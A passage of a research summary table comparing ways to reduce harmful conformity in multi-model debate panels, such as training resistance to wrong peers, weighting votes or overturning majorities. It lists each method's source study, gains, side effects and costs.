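| Remove labels | Choi and colleagues, copies of one model | 64% fewer right answers lost to wrong peers | 15% fewer corrections | Almost none |
| Instruct models not to conform | Cui and colleagues, mixed panels | −0.2 to +1.7 points with an ordinary vote | Some weak models keep wrong answers | Longer prompts and replies |
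| Train models to resist and accept | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 70B model | Keeps 80% of right answers, up from 55% | None in this test; accepted corrections also rise, from 62% to 69% | Training the model |
| Score the whole transcript | Cui and colleagues, mixed panels | 6.5–8.7 points above a vote on the last answers | Not reported | No extra model calls |
| Weight votes by estimated reliability | Cherian and colleagues, visual puzzles | 1.2–4.2 points above a majority vote | Not reported | Up to 15 calls a round with three models |
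| Train a classifier to overturn majorities | He and colleagues, 686 splits | 39 right overturns | 9 wrong overturns | Nine debate answers, an optional GPT-4o rating and training data |
| Let a language model overturn majorities | He and colleagues, the same splits | 70 right overturns | 94 wrong overturns, some perhaps harmless | Nine debate answers and a GPT-4o call |
| Overturn a vote if six of eight programs agree | Ma and Zhang, mathematics | 2.6 rescues per 100 questions | None observed | Writing and running eight programs |
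| Let the weaker model's vote stand unless five of eight stronger answers agree | Ma and Zhang, three pairs | At best 1.8 points above the stronger model, not significant | Up to 4.7 points below it | 24 answers instead of 16 |
| Send a minority report to a person | No direct test | Unknown | Unknown | A person's time for each report |
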